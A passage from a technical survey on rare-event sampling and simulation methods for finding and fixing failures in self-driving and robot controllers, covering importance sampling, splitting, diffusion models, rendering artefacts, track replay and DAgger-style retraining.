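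These figures overstate the saving. In the laser experiment, the comparison of 100,000 weighted runs with 100,000 plain ones leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) used to learn the proposal. O'Kelly and colleagues also had to keep the proposal close to p to prevent unstable weights, which probably limited the gain. At one of four danger thresholds, the weighted estimate was about 2.5 standard errors below a reference from 1.3 million plain runs. This may be chance, but a proposal that misses some failures would also produce a low estimate.

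### Multilevel splitting on a commercial system

Multilevel splitting needs no formula for the proposal. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones, using thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > 0 for the safety score:

P = P(ρ ≤ L₁) × P(ρ ≤ L₂ | ρ ≤ L₁) × … × P(ρ ≤ 0 | ρ ≤ last level)

Suppose the tester draws 3,600 runs from p and sets L₁ so that the 360 most dangerous fall below it. The first factor is then 0.1. The algorithm replaces the other 3,240 runs with copies of those 360. It changes each copy slightly, for example by moving a car back a metre, and reruns it. If the new run is still below L₁, the algorithm accepts the change with a probability that depends on how likely the new conditions are under p. If it rejects the change or the new run is not below L₁, it keeps the old version. This procedure, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, keeps the runs below L₁ in the proportions they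 would have under p. The algorithm then sets L₂ in the same way.

With four stages of 0.1 each, the estimate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The relative error would be about 10% after 14,400 runs if the runs were independent. The error is larger in practice because modified copies resemble their originals, and making several changes to each copy takes several runs. The method also misses a type of failure if none of the early runs comes near it.

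Norden and colleagues used splitting to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that Comma AI sells for ordinary cars. They ran it in CARLA on about 1 km of highway with five other vehicles, varying the traffic and the weather, and counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. About one run in 10,000 failed, which is one failure per 1,250 miles at 20 m/s and ten seconds per run. Many real cars with OpenPilot also have radar, which CARLA could not simulate, so they might avoid some of these failures.

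Splitting reduced the variance up to tenfold for the rarest events, but plain sampling did better for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns random noise into samples with known probabilities, on the failures that splitting had found. With this network as the proposal, the variance was about 100 times lower than with plain sampling. This comparison is fairer than the one on I-80 because plain sampling was given extra runs to match those used by splitting.

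The failures fell into four groups, one for each combination of sun or rain with low or high speed relative to other cars. In one crash, the low sun blinded the camera, and the vision network correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner handled this uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would not have revealed the problem.

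### Bridge sampling

Splitting uses hard thresholds, so a run just above a level counts for nothing and the gradient of the score is no help. Sinha and colleagues replace the thresholds with a gradual penalty. At stage k, a failing run keeps its full probability p(w), while a safe one has the weight

p(w) · exp( −β_k · ρ(w) )

The factor β_k starts at zero and rises with each stage, so safe runs gradually disappear from the samples. The later system *RADIUM* weights its conditions in much the same way.

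Let Z_k be the total weight at stage k, with Z₀ = 1. Bridge sampling estimates how much the total shrinks from one stage to the next. If r(w) is the new weight of a run divided by its old weight, then

Z_k / Z_{k−1} = (average of √r over the old sample) / (average of 1/√r over the new sample)

For example, suppose 90% of runs are safe by the same margin and 10% fail, and the first penalty cuts the weight of safe runs to a quarter. The average of √r over the old sample is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Failures make up 30.8% of the new sample, where the average of 1/√r is 1.69. The total weight has therefore fallen to 0.55/1.69 = 0.325, and 0.325 × 0.308 gives the original failure probability of 0.1. Averaging r over the old sample alone would also estimate the total weight, but with a larger error when the samples overlap little. A normalizing flow increases the overlap by reshaping both samples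 into a similar bell curve.

Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of runs, between 50,000 and 100,000. The typical relative errors over ten trials were:

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Splitting | Bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
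| Racing from images, AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing from images, WorldModelRacer | 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The number of runs a method needs for a given accuracy grows with the square of its error, so bridge sampling needs about 100 times fewer runs for the first rocket and 5 to 8 times fewer for the racing controllers. The racing simulator provides no gradients, so the method used gradients from a surrogate model. In the racing tests, a "failure" was a very low score on a track, which need not involve a crash.

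The two racing controllers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed about 2.6 times as often as the other. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, a controller was formally proven to succeed from every start at rest, but it occasionally failed when the car started with a tiny random speed.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train the surrounding vehicles to produce dangerous situations, but crashes are so rare that the learning signal is lost in noise. Liu and Feng show that if ordinary driving contributes zero on average to the gradient that trains the network, leaving it out removes the noise it adds without changing the expected gradient. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance falls by at least a factor of a million. This result assumes that the size of a sample's gradient is unrelated to whether the sample is critical,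 which is most plausible early in training. The critical samples must also include near misses, because the network has to learn what separates them from crashes.

Dense reinforcement learning, which Shuo Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, puts this into practice. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2024 follow-up, describes an algorithm that starts from critical situations, deletes the uncritical states from each recorded run, joins the remaining states, and passes the reward for a crash back along the shortened chain.

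The researchers tested real cars on two tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual traffic that they had trained in this way. According to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method makes testing thousands of times faster and reduces the test miles by 99.99%. That percentage implies a factor of 10,000, but the university's headline gives 1,000. Because the other vehicles were virtual, the tests probably reveal more about the cars' decisions than about their cameras. As with any proposal distribution, estimating a crash rate also requires weighting the crashes.

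### Diffusion models that generate failures

Bell curves and similar simple shapes describe complicated sets of failures badly, so *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Training gradually adds noise to examples and teaches the network to remove it, so that it can then generate new examples from pure noise. Here each example is a sequence of disturbances, and the network also takes as input the desired robustness of the resulting run.

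The network first learns from ordinary disturbances. In each later round, the algorithm uses the network to generate 10,000 disturbance sequences, with requested robustness values between the current threshold and the failure level. The simulator runs these sequences and measures their actual robustness. The algorithm then lowers the threshold, usually to the median measured value, and retrains the network on all sequences so far whose measured robustness is below the previous threshold. The rounds end when the threshold reaches the failure level.

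Delecki and colleagues tested the method on five problems, of which the two largest were a simulated lunar lander with 400 disturbances and an F-16's automatic system for avoiding the ground with 1,200. Coverage is the share of true failures that have at least one generated sample nearby:

| Method | Lander: coverage | Lander: samples that fail | F-16: coverage | F-16: samples that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
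| Diffusion | 88% | 67% | 98% | 69% |
| Cross-entropy, two bell curves | none | 0% | 34% | 42% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 3% | 91% | 0.2% | 41% |

Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail most often, but nearly always in the same way. None of the five systems used a camera, and most followed hand-written control rules.

The diffusion method generates failures without estimating their probability. Delecki and colleagues estimated the failure probabilities they report using plain simulation, which they also needed to measure coverage. For the lander, this took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. A tester with a new system would have no such reference, so they could not tell whether the network had missed a type of failure.

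*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies the idea to sensor noise that causes collisions in driving. Up to 21% of the diffusion model's samples led to a collision. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced a higher share of collisions than the diffusion model, but it generated too few of two types of failure and too many of a third that is rare in reality.

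### Which failures to fix first

A raw list of failures can lead engineers to prioritize the wrong causes. In the numerical example, 80 of the 112 failures found involved low sun, but the weights sum to 0.02 for low sun and 0.08 for hard braking, so hard braking causes 80% of failures under natural conditions. If the crashes differ in severity, engineers can multiply each weight by the expected harm.

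Groups of failures should be ranked by their total probability rather than by the likelihood of a single scenario, because many unlikely scenarios can together cause more crashes than a few likely ones. Norden and colleagues found that the median OpenPilot failure in rain was twice as likely as the median failure in direct sunlight, but this does not establish that rain causes more crashes overall.

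Likelihood also matters in the training data. Suppose one in 1,000 cars that drift towards the line from the next lane then cuts in, and a crash is as bad as 500 needless emergency stops. The expected harm of carrying on is 500/1,000, or half a needless stop, so the controller should not brake yet. If one in seven such cars in the retraining data cuts in, the expected harm appears to be about 71 stops, and a controller trained on these data will brake for every car that drifts. Liu and Feng describe the same danger for models that predict other drivers, where overestimating dangerous behaviour makes a vehicle too cautious and underestimating it leads to unexpected failures.

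Weights can correct this. Training then minimises the average of

[p(w)/q(w)] · s(w) · loss(w)

where q is the distribution of the training data and s(w) is the severity of getting the scenario wrong. In the example, each cut-in has a weight of 0.007 and each harmless drift a weight of about 1.2, which restores the natural ratio. The network still sees many cut-ins, so its estimate of the gradient is much less noisy than with natural data. The severity term is essential for planners that learn by imitation. Their loss measures the distance from a recorded path, so without s(w) a rare crash would count no more than a slightly untidy turn. Weights matter less when the danger is obvious, for example when an oncoming car is already in the lane, because the network can learn a separate response to it.

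The STRIVE and KING experiments show some signs of the problem. STRIVE's planner collided more often in ordinary scenes after tuning that included altered ones, and the KING controller completed less of its route after training only on attacks. Work on failure sampling has concentrated on evaluation, and Sinha and colleagues list repairing the controller as future work. RADIUM comes closest to testing the idea, because it draws failures roughly in proportion to their natural likelihood before repairing the controller.

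### When the probability model is wrong

All these estimates depend on p(w), and data are scarcest for rare conditions. If engineers fit a bell curve to ordinary braking and set its width 10% too small, they underestimate the frequency of braking four standard deviations above average by a factor of more than four. Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error, because the simulations still rely on the wrong p(w). Sinha and colleagues assume that p(w) is known and warn that a mismatch with reality could lead to overconfidence.

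Engineers can at least measure how much the answer depends on p. The runs from q remain valid when p changes, so only the weights need recalculating. If hard braking is twice as common as assumed, the failure probability in the example rises from 1 to 1.8 in 10,000. If low sun is ten times as common, it rises to 2.8 in 10,000, and sun replaces braking as the first failure to fix. Sinha and colleagues recommend distributional robustness, which means finding the worst result over a range of plausible models. If the range allows both changes at once, the worst result is 3.6 in 10,000. The recalculation works only for conditions that q samples often enough, and engineers still have to justify the range.

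The assumed frequency of each condition can also change which of two controllers looks safer, for example if one fails mostly in rain and the other mostly in traffic jams. Weng and colleagues argue that a failure rate alone does not describe safety, because it doesn't show which states lead to failure. They propose mapping the states in which a system almost always stays safe, much as the tubes did for TaxiNet.

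O'Kelly and colleagues reply that their method still finds dangerous scenarios efficiently when p is inaccurate. This is a good reason to use sampling to generate training data, but the estimated failure probabilities are still unreliable. Norden and colleagues add that no search can correct for unrealistic models of human behaviour or an unrealistic rendering engine.

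## Rendered images and whether simulated failures happen in reality

A simulated crash is worth learning from only if the controller would also crash in the real version of the scene. Rendered images can cause false failures or hide real ones. For example, a controller may fail to recognise a badly drawn car when it would have recognised a real one. A simulator that leaves out glare may hide failures that would occur when glare blocks a real camera's view of the road. Which errors are likely depends on how the simulator makes its images.

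### Graphics engines

CARLA and X-Plane draw images from 3D models, as video games do. At each step of a closed-loop run, a physics model computes how the controller's command moves the vehicle. The rendering engine then works out which surface each pixel shows, computes the pixel's colour from the material and the light, and passes the image to the controller. The simulator stores the position of every object, so it can detect collisions exactly.

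False failures arise mainly when a controller trained on real photographs is tested on the engine's simplified textures and shadows. Training the controller on images from the same engine, as with TaxiNet, removes this mismatch, but the failures found may then be specific to that engine. Tests in the engine also miss any failure whose cause nobody modelled, such as worn paint, dirt on the lens or reflections on a wet road.

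### Reconstructions of recorded drives

Reconstruction methods fit a 3D scene to camera recordings of a real street. A neural radiance field, the kind of renderer behind NeuroNCAP, is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density, from which the renderer computes opacity. Gaussian splatting, which the closed-loop driving simulator HUGSIM uses, stores the scene as a large number of coloured, partly transparent blobs and usually renders faster. Both methods compute a pixel by blending everything along the camera's line of sight:

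C = Σ c_i · α_i · (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2)…(1 − α_{i−1})

Here c_i is the colour of the i-th element along the line and α_i is its opacity. The remaining factors give the share of light that passes through the elements in front. If a stray blob with an opacity of 0.5 is in front of a solid red car, the pixel is half the blob's colour and half red.

In each closed-loop step, the vehicle model moves the car, then the renderer repositions the virtual camera and the other vehicles and renders the scene again. This works well near the recorded path. But if the tested car swerves 3 m to avoid a collision, the camera sees surfaces that the original car recorded poorly or not at all, and the image may blur or fill with stray blobs. Image quality therefore tends to fall just as the controller tries to avoid the collision, which can make it fail in simulation when it would have succeeded in reality.

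Tests in reconstructions also miss failures, because each reconstruction normally keeps the light and weather of the original recording. A vehicle inserted without a proper shadow may even be easier to detect than a real one.

### Generative video models

Some generative models produce images from a layout. A traffic simulator tracks the vehicles and lanes, and a network such as MagicDrive turns their positions into camera views. In each closed-loop step, the controller plans a path from these views, the traffic simulator moves the car along it, and the network generates the next views. Collisions can still be computed from the stored positions.

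A video world model instead predicts future images from past images and the robot's planned actions. In a closed loop, the controller proposes a path, the model generates the next stretch of video, and the controller plans again from the last frames. The model keeps no separate record of where anything is, so a person or another network has to judge from the video whether a crash happened. Some researchers also use these models as environments for reinforcement learning.

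Generative models can show new manoeuvres from any angle, but they don't guarantee that a car will keep its shape or even stay in the scene. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Vista, a driving world model. The original version, which had not been trained on collisions, made the other vehicle disappear as a collision approached, so a tester would have recorded a safe run.

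### Challenger: searching first and rendering afterwards

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, turn recorded nuScenes scenes into videos of aggressive driving. They avoid the cost of rendering every attempt by searching over paths alone. For a randomly chosen vehicle in the scene, the procedure is as follows:

1. A diffusion model trained on ordinary driving proposes a batch of paths.
2. A steering controller and the kinematic bicycle model simulate how the vehicle would follow each path.
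3. A score rewards close encounters with the tested car and penalises collisions and departures from the road.
4. The program resamples the best paths, adds noise, and uses the diffusion model to turn them back into realistic paths for the next round.

After the last round, the program keeps the scene only if the attacker hits nothing and the tested car could drive safely along its recorded path. The video generator MagicDriveDiT then produces the video for six cameras. In a test on 20 scenes, UniAD failed in 6.17% of samples with the full search, 3.49% without the repeated rounds and 0.13% with the rounds but without the score.

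Xu and colleagues also passed the original, unaltered scenes through the same generator. This control shows how much of the increase in collisions comes from the rendering. The rates below are averages over the three-second planning period:

| Planner | Original images | Same scenes, re-rendered | Scenes with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
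| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

Xu and colleagues report increases in collision rate of 8.6 to 26.1 times over the original images. The re-rendered scenes are the fairer baseline because they share the generator's flaws. Collision rates with an attacker are about 7 to 19 times as high as in those scenes, so rendering alone does not explain the increase.

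However, the control covers only ordinary traffic, and a car that cuts in sharply is harder to render. The attack videos scored slightly lower than the re-rendered ones on a measure of how consistently objects keep their appearance, so some collisions may result from a badly rendered attacking car. The test was also open-loop, so the planners had no chance to correct an unsafe path.

### Adversarial traffic with generated images in a closed loop

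Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, let the tested planner react. Their platform runs each of 500 recorded traffic segments from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset twice. In the first run, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the planner drives, and the platform stores the planner's path. A prediction network then suggests 32 possible paths for one of the other vehicles, each with a probability p. The platform picks the path with the highest score and uses it in the second run:

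score = p · c^a · exp(−b·J), with c = γ^(t − 1)

Here t is the time step at which the path first hits the tested car's stored path, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and J measures how jerky the motion is. The weights a and b set the importance of the collision and of smoothness. For example, with γ = 0.9, a = 1 and equally smooth motion, a path that has a probability of 5% and collides at step 3 scores 0.041, while one that has a probability of 10% and collides at step 11 scores 0.035.

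Twice per simulated second, an image generator receives the lanes and the boxes around all vehicles, projected into each camera view, together with the previous image. It draws new views in ten steps, the planner turns them into a path, and the MetaDrive simulator moves the car. Both planners did much worse with the adversary:

| | UniAD, ordinary traffic | UniAD, adversary | VAD, ordinary traffic | VAD, adversary |
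|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments completed | 86.7% | 39.8% | 80.6% | 40.8% |
| Driving score (0 to 1) | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |

Geng and colleagues attribute the crashes to the adversary rather than to image quality. They point to a scene that both planners completed in ordinary traffic but crashed in once the adversary appeared. The comparison is useful because the same generator drew both versions, but it does not rule out that the adversary and poor images caused the crashes together. UniAD scored 37.9 for detecting objects in real nuScenes images and 18.5 in generated versions of them. Overlooking a car often has no consequences in ordinary traffic but becomes dangerous when an adversary is present, so poor images could have contributed to the crashes.

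The scoring formula also favours early collisions, which leave little time to react, and it does not take into account whether the tested car could have escaped. The results show that the platform finds difficult situations efficiently, but not how many of the crashes a better planner would have avoided.

### StressDream: steering a video model towards bad outcomes

A world model can produce many futures for the same actions. If a robot arm drops an open bag of coffee beans into a container, the beans may spill in some generated videos and stay in the bag in others. A tester who generates only one video can easily miss the spill, so StressDream searches for it.

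The search uses the fact that a diffusion model starts from random noise. With the past images and the robot's actions held fixed, this noise alone determines the video, so changing the noise changes the future that the model shows. Vista's noise consists of 921,600 numbers, and that of Ctrl-World, a model for robot arms, of 57,600. Seo and colleagues adjust all of these numbers with gradients, as follows:

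1. The world model generates a video from the current noise.
2. A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, receives the video and a question such as "Is the coffee bean spilled?" The score is log P(yes) − log P(no). It is −1.39 when the probability of "yes" is 20% and +1.39 when it is 80%.
3. Backpropagation through the vision-language model shows how each part of the video would have to change to raise the score.
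4. The program moves the noise in that direction, with a correction that keeps it similar to ordinary random noise.
5. After 10 rounds for the robot arm or 20 for driving, the program returns the video with the highest score.

The correction in step 4 keeps the search from producing distorted objects or impossible motion. These can appear when the noise is unusual, because the world model learned to turn typical random noise into video. The length of a random noise vector with D numbers is almost always close to √D. For Vista, √D is 960, and the length rarely differs from it by more than 2. The program penalises other lengths and resets the length if it is off by more than 3. Two further penalties discourage regular patterns in the noise and correlations between its numbers.

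An exact gradient would also have to pass back through the 50 steps in which the world model turns noise into video. Seo and colleagues skip those steps and apply the video's gradient directly to the noise. With Ctrl-World, they could also compute the exact gradient. The shortcut raised the score but the exact gradient did not, possibly because of rounding errors. Steering one Vista video still takes about 30 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

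### How well the imagined failures match true ones

Seo and colleagues first tested StressDream on a simulated car whose true dynamics they knew. At each step, the car had a 20% chance of turning the opposite way to its command. They ran each sequence of commands up to 10,000 times under the true dynamics to find out whether the car could hit an obstacle. They used a simple safety score instead of the vision-language model. StressDream detected most of the dangerous sequences and flagged few of the safe ones. Without the penalties on unusual noise, it generated many crashes that could not happen.

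For the robot arm, they collected 100 real failures across six tasks, such as stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans. They gave Ctrl-World the first images and the recorded actions of each attempt. Steering raised the share of failures that appeared in the generated videos from 54% to 94%.

This recall has to be weighed against the false alarms, because a program that always predicted failure would have 100% recall. StressDream also simulated failures for some attempts that had succeeded on the real robot. Seo and colleagues argue that these are not necessarily errors, because a risky movement can succeed by luck. For example, the camera images don't show exactly how many beans are in the bag, and the same movement might spill them from a fuller one. This explanation is reasonable, but it could be used to excuse any false alarm. Repeating each flagged movement on the real robot with different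 amounts of beans would show how often it fails, but Seo and colleagues do not report such a test.

Some evidence suggests that steering does not simply force the requested event into the video. StressDream produced a spill from an open coffee bag but not from a closed one or from an open bag of sticky sweets. When Seo and colleagues asked for collisions, the original version of Vista could not produce them convincingly even with steering, but a version also trained on crash videos could. This result also shows that a steered search cannot find a real danger that the world model has not learned to represent. Seo and colleagues call an outcome plausible if the world model supports it, but such an outcome may still be physically impossible.

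The robot's actions in these tests were fixed in advance, so StressDream assesses a planned movement rather than a controller that reacts when it detects the spill starting.

### Using the imagined failures to improve a policy

Seo and colleagues then used the alarms to fine-tune π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, which maps images and a written instruction to robot actions. They had 40 successful demonstrations per task. Each demonstration got a weight of 1 if it still succeeded in the steered video and 0.1 if it failed. The weight affected both how often training used the demonstration and how much each use counted, so a flagged demonstration had roughly a hundredth of the normal influence.

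In 20 runs per task, the policy trained this way succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 39% for a policy trained on the same demonstrations with equal weights. The weighted policy did better on every task. This suggests that many alarms identified risky movements, because removing good demonstrations at random would be unlikely to help. However, the comparison does not show how much of the gain required steering, because weights based on unsteered videos might have produced part of it.

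### Replaying simulated failures on a test track

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing (2022)* raises the concern that failures found in simulation may never happen in reality. The most direct check is to stage the same scenario physically. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, for the LGSVL simulator.

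In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases and repeated each several times on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform:

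| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but near unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs. If the simulator had no predictive value and the runs were independent, a split this uneven between the unsafe and safe cases would occur less than one time in 100. The simulation was therefore a good guide to which tests to stage. The 62.5% is very uncertain because it comes from eight runs of only two cases from a single scenario.

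There was also a failure on the track that did not occur in simulation, so replaying only the simulated failures would have missed it. In that case, the simulated car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian, but the distance fell to 1.94 m in one of three track runs.

The experiment gives little evidence about camera images, because Apollo detected obstacles with a laser scanner. Fremont and colleagues attribute only one of the six unsafe track runs to perception. In that run, which ended in the collision, the software lost track of the pedestrian for at least a second. In four others, the planner switched between yielding and driving on, and in the sixth, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

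### When the same test gives different results

A flaky test can pass or fail when nothing in it has changed. To measure this variation, Fremont and colleagues used the timings recorded in four track runs to simulate each run five times with identical settings. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which finds the largest mismatch between two paths in position or timing. Identical simulations differed from one another by about 1 to 4 metres or seconds on average, while the real path differed from the simulated ones by 5 to 11.

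The LGSVL simulator is deterministic, so the variation between identical simulations came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. Other differences widened the gap between simulation and track. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope, and on the track a person had to start the dummy when a timer ran out.

Flakiness can make a search look less reliable than it is. Suppose 900 scenarios each fail 1% of the time and another 100 each fail half the time. Running each scenario once produces about 59 failures, nine from the first group and 50 from the second. If the tester reruns those 59, only about 25 fail again, even with a perfect simulator. Chance variation in Apollo, rather than errors in the simulator, may also partly explain the three safe track runs of simulated failures.

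Testers should rerun each failing scenario several times and record how often the failure recurs. A scenario that fails in three of ten runs can still be a real danger, because the software's behavior may vary in the same way on the road.

### Checks that filter out artefacts

A tester can first check whether the controller detected the vehicle it hit. If it did, an unrecognisable image probably did not cause the crash. The controller had detected the vehicle in nearly all the NeuroNCAP collisions that Seyam and colleagues examined. A tester should not discard every crash in which the controller missed the vehicle, because some may be genuine failures of perception. A separate detector trained on real photographs can help to distinguish these from crashes caused by unrecognisable images. The controller is the more likely cause if the detector finds the vehicle that the controller missed,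 but the image is suspect if both miss it.

Another check is to change the renderer while keeping the traffic the same. Re-rendering ordinary scenes, as Xu and colleagues did, measures how much the renderer disturbs the planner in general. Rendering a dangerous scene with a second, unrelated method tests whether that particular failure occurs with both renderers. If each renderer independently produced a false failure in 20% of safe scenes, only 4% of those scenes would fail in both. Two generators trained on the same recordings may make the same errors, however, so a graphics engine and a reconstruction make a better pair. The *Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* reports a similar recommendation to use several simulators. A tester who requires both renderers to agree will, however, discard real failures that appear in only one.

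Physical replay is the strongest check, but it is slow. At GoMentum, about eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario and another half day for around 25 runs. Testers can reserve it for a sample of the failures that pass the faster checks, plus some simulated successes to see whether they fail in reality. In the newest work on camera-based driving, neither Xu and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues replayed their generated crashes with a real car, so the share of those crashes that would happen on a road is unknown.

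## Retraining on failures paired with a correct response

A controller that learns by imitation needs pairs of an observation o and a correct action a*. Training adjusts the controller π to reduce

loss = ‖π(o) − a*‖

A recorded crash supplies o, the images on the way to the crash, but not a*, the correct response. The actions in the recording caused the crash, so training on them would teach the controller to crash again. The original human path often can't supply a* either. If a search inserts an oncoming van into a recorded street, the human's path may lead into the van. AdvSim and Challenger avoided this problem by keeping the recorded path safe, but that rules out every scenario in which the car has to leave the path.

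The missing action is the corrective label, and it can come from four sources:

| Source | What it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's stored data | Exact positions of all objects | Does not say what the robot should do |
| Privileged expert, a driving program that reads those positions | An action for any state the controller reaches | May react wrongly, or to things the camera cannot see |
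| Path solver | A collision-free path for one scenario | Usually assumes that other vehicles won't react |
| Human | Judgement based on the same images | Slow and expensive |

### Labels from the simulator

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, searched for images that a network got wrong, added them to the training set with the right answers, and retrained the network. The network, squeezeDet, draws boxes around cars in road images. An image generator pasted pictures of one to three cars onto a road background. Because the generator set the position of each car, it could also supply the correct boxes.

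After training on 1,500 random images, squeezeDet reached about 98% precision (the share of its boxes that match a car) and 98% recall (the share of cars it finds) on ordinary test images. The search still found hundreds of images on which precision or recall fell below 75%. Adding 750 of these counterexamples to the training set raised precision on other counterexamples by 14 to 16 percentage points. Cropping, flipping and blurring existing images, the standard way to enlarge a dataset, raised it by 5 points.

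This comparison favours the counterexamples, because they were new scenes while the standard method only altered old ones. Adding another 750 random images from the generator would have shown how much of the gain came from selecting errors.

Dreossi and colleagues also kept an error table listing the car model, background, brightness and other properties of each counterexample. One analysis found that the network tended to miss white cars driving away on forest roads. A search restricted to the conditions that recurred in the table found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random sampling. Retraining on 250 of these images worked about as well as retraining on 750 of the others. *VERIFAI* (2019) includes both the augmentation and the error table in the toolkit that Fremont and colleagues used on TaxiNet.

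Labels of this kind are enough to retrain a detector or TaxiNet, but an end-to-end planner also has to learn how to respond to the car in the bounding box.

### Dataset aggregation

Recordings of good driving contain correct actions only for the states that a good driver visits. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain how this gap lets mistakes compound. If a controller picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states a good driver visits, its first mistake can take it to a state that the training data don't cover, where it may keep making mistakes until the end of the run. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as T²ε instead of Tε. With one error per 1,000 steps and a run of 300 steps, Tε is 0.3 and T²ε is 90.

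Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects labels in the states that the controller itself reaches:

1. The expert drives. The program stores each state s with the expert's action π*(s) in a dataset D and trains a first controller on D.
2. The current controller drives, and the program records the states it visits.
3. The expert states what it would have done in each of these states, and the program adds the answers to D.
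4. The program trains a new controller on all of D and returns to step 2.
5. After N rounds, the program keeps the controller that performed best in validation.

In one variant, the expert takes some of the actions in step 2, but less often with each round. This keeps a poor early controller from filling D with states that a better one would never reach.

With enough data and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the controllers has an expected cost of no more than

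(expert's cost) + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the average error of the best single controller over all the states visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road, u is small because the expert soon recovers. If one wrong action makes a crash unavoidable, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

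Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A human supplied the correct steering for each game image, five times a second. Training on more of the human's own laps did not help, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off the track. This required about 15,000 human labels, or 50 minutes of driving.

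In a second game, Super Mario Bros., a planning program with access to the game's internal state provided the labels. The controller trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings contained no examples of getting over one from right beside it.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

Research on driving in CARLA also uses planning programs as experts. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) checked whether the responses of one such program, PDM-Lite, would have prevented crashes. The controller was SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model and drives from a front camera.

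SimLingo drove until it crashed, and PDM-Lite then produced a plan for each moment of the two seconds before the crash. A short simulation predicted the result of each plan. About 30% of the plans still led to a collision, including 43% of those from the last second. PDM-Lite follows a fixed path and reacts to danger mainly by braking fully, which is not enough once the car is too close. Using these plans as training labels would therefore teach SimLingo some responses that fail to prevent a collision.

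Zhong and colleagues therefore gave the expert more options. If braking on the planned path would not prevent the collision, the expert shifts the path sideways in steps of 20 cm, up to 3 m. Inside junctions, it also considers slowing to a half or a quarter of the current speed instead of stopping. It tests each combination with the kinematic bicycle model and picks the first that stays within the permitted lanes and avoids every other vehicle.

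They also changed when the expert takes over. SimLingo never reaches the dangerous states if the expert takes over too early, and no action helps if it takes over too late. The new expert normally waits until braking alone would not prevent the collision but a shifted path still would, which is usually less than a second before the predicted impact.

The expert also ignores vehicles outside SimLingo's field of view, because a label that depends on a car approaching from behind would teach SimLingo to brake or swerve for no visible reason. For the same reason, the program discards any moments before a crash when the camera could not see the other vehicle.

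The training data came from two sets of runs. In one, SimLingo drove until it crashed or broke a traffic rule, and the program kept the two seconds before and after. In the other, the expert stepped in before the crash, and the program kept the next two seconds. Both sets also included recoveries from long standstills. Zhong and colleagues mixed the resulting 51,000 samples with SimLingo's original data in a three-to-one ratio and trained for five passes through the data (epochs).

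| Closed-loop benchmark | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive (short routes) | Success rate | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| Longest6 v2 (long routes) | Driving score, out of 100 | 22 | 44 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar scenarios | Success rate | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Fail2Drive, altered scenarios | Success rate | 55.0% | 66.0% |

The 66.4% is for the version of SimLingo that Zhong and colleagues retrained, which has a newer language model than the published version. They measured their headline gain of 6.2 points on Bench2Drive against the published version's 67.3%. None of these figures is a collision rate, although collisions caused 53 of the 68 Bench2Drive failures that they analysed before retraining.

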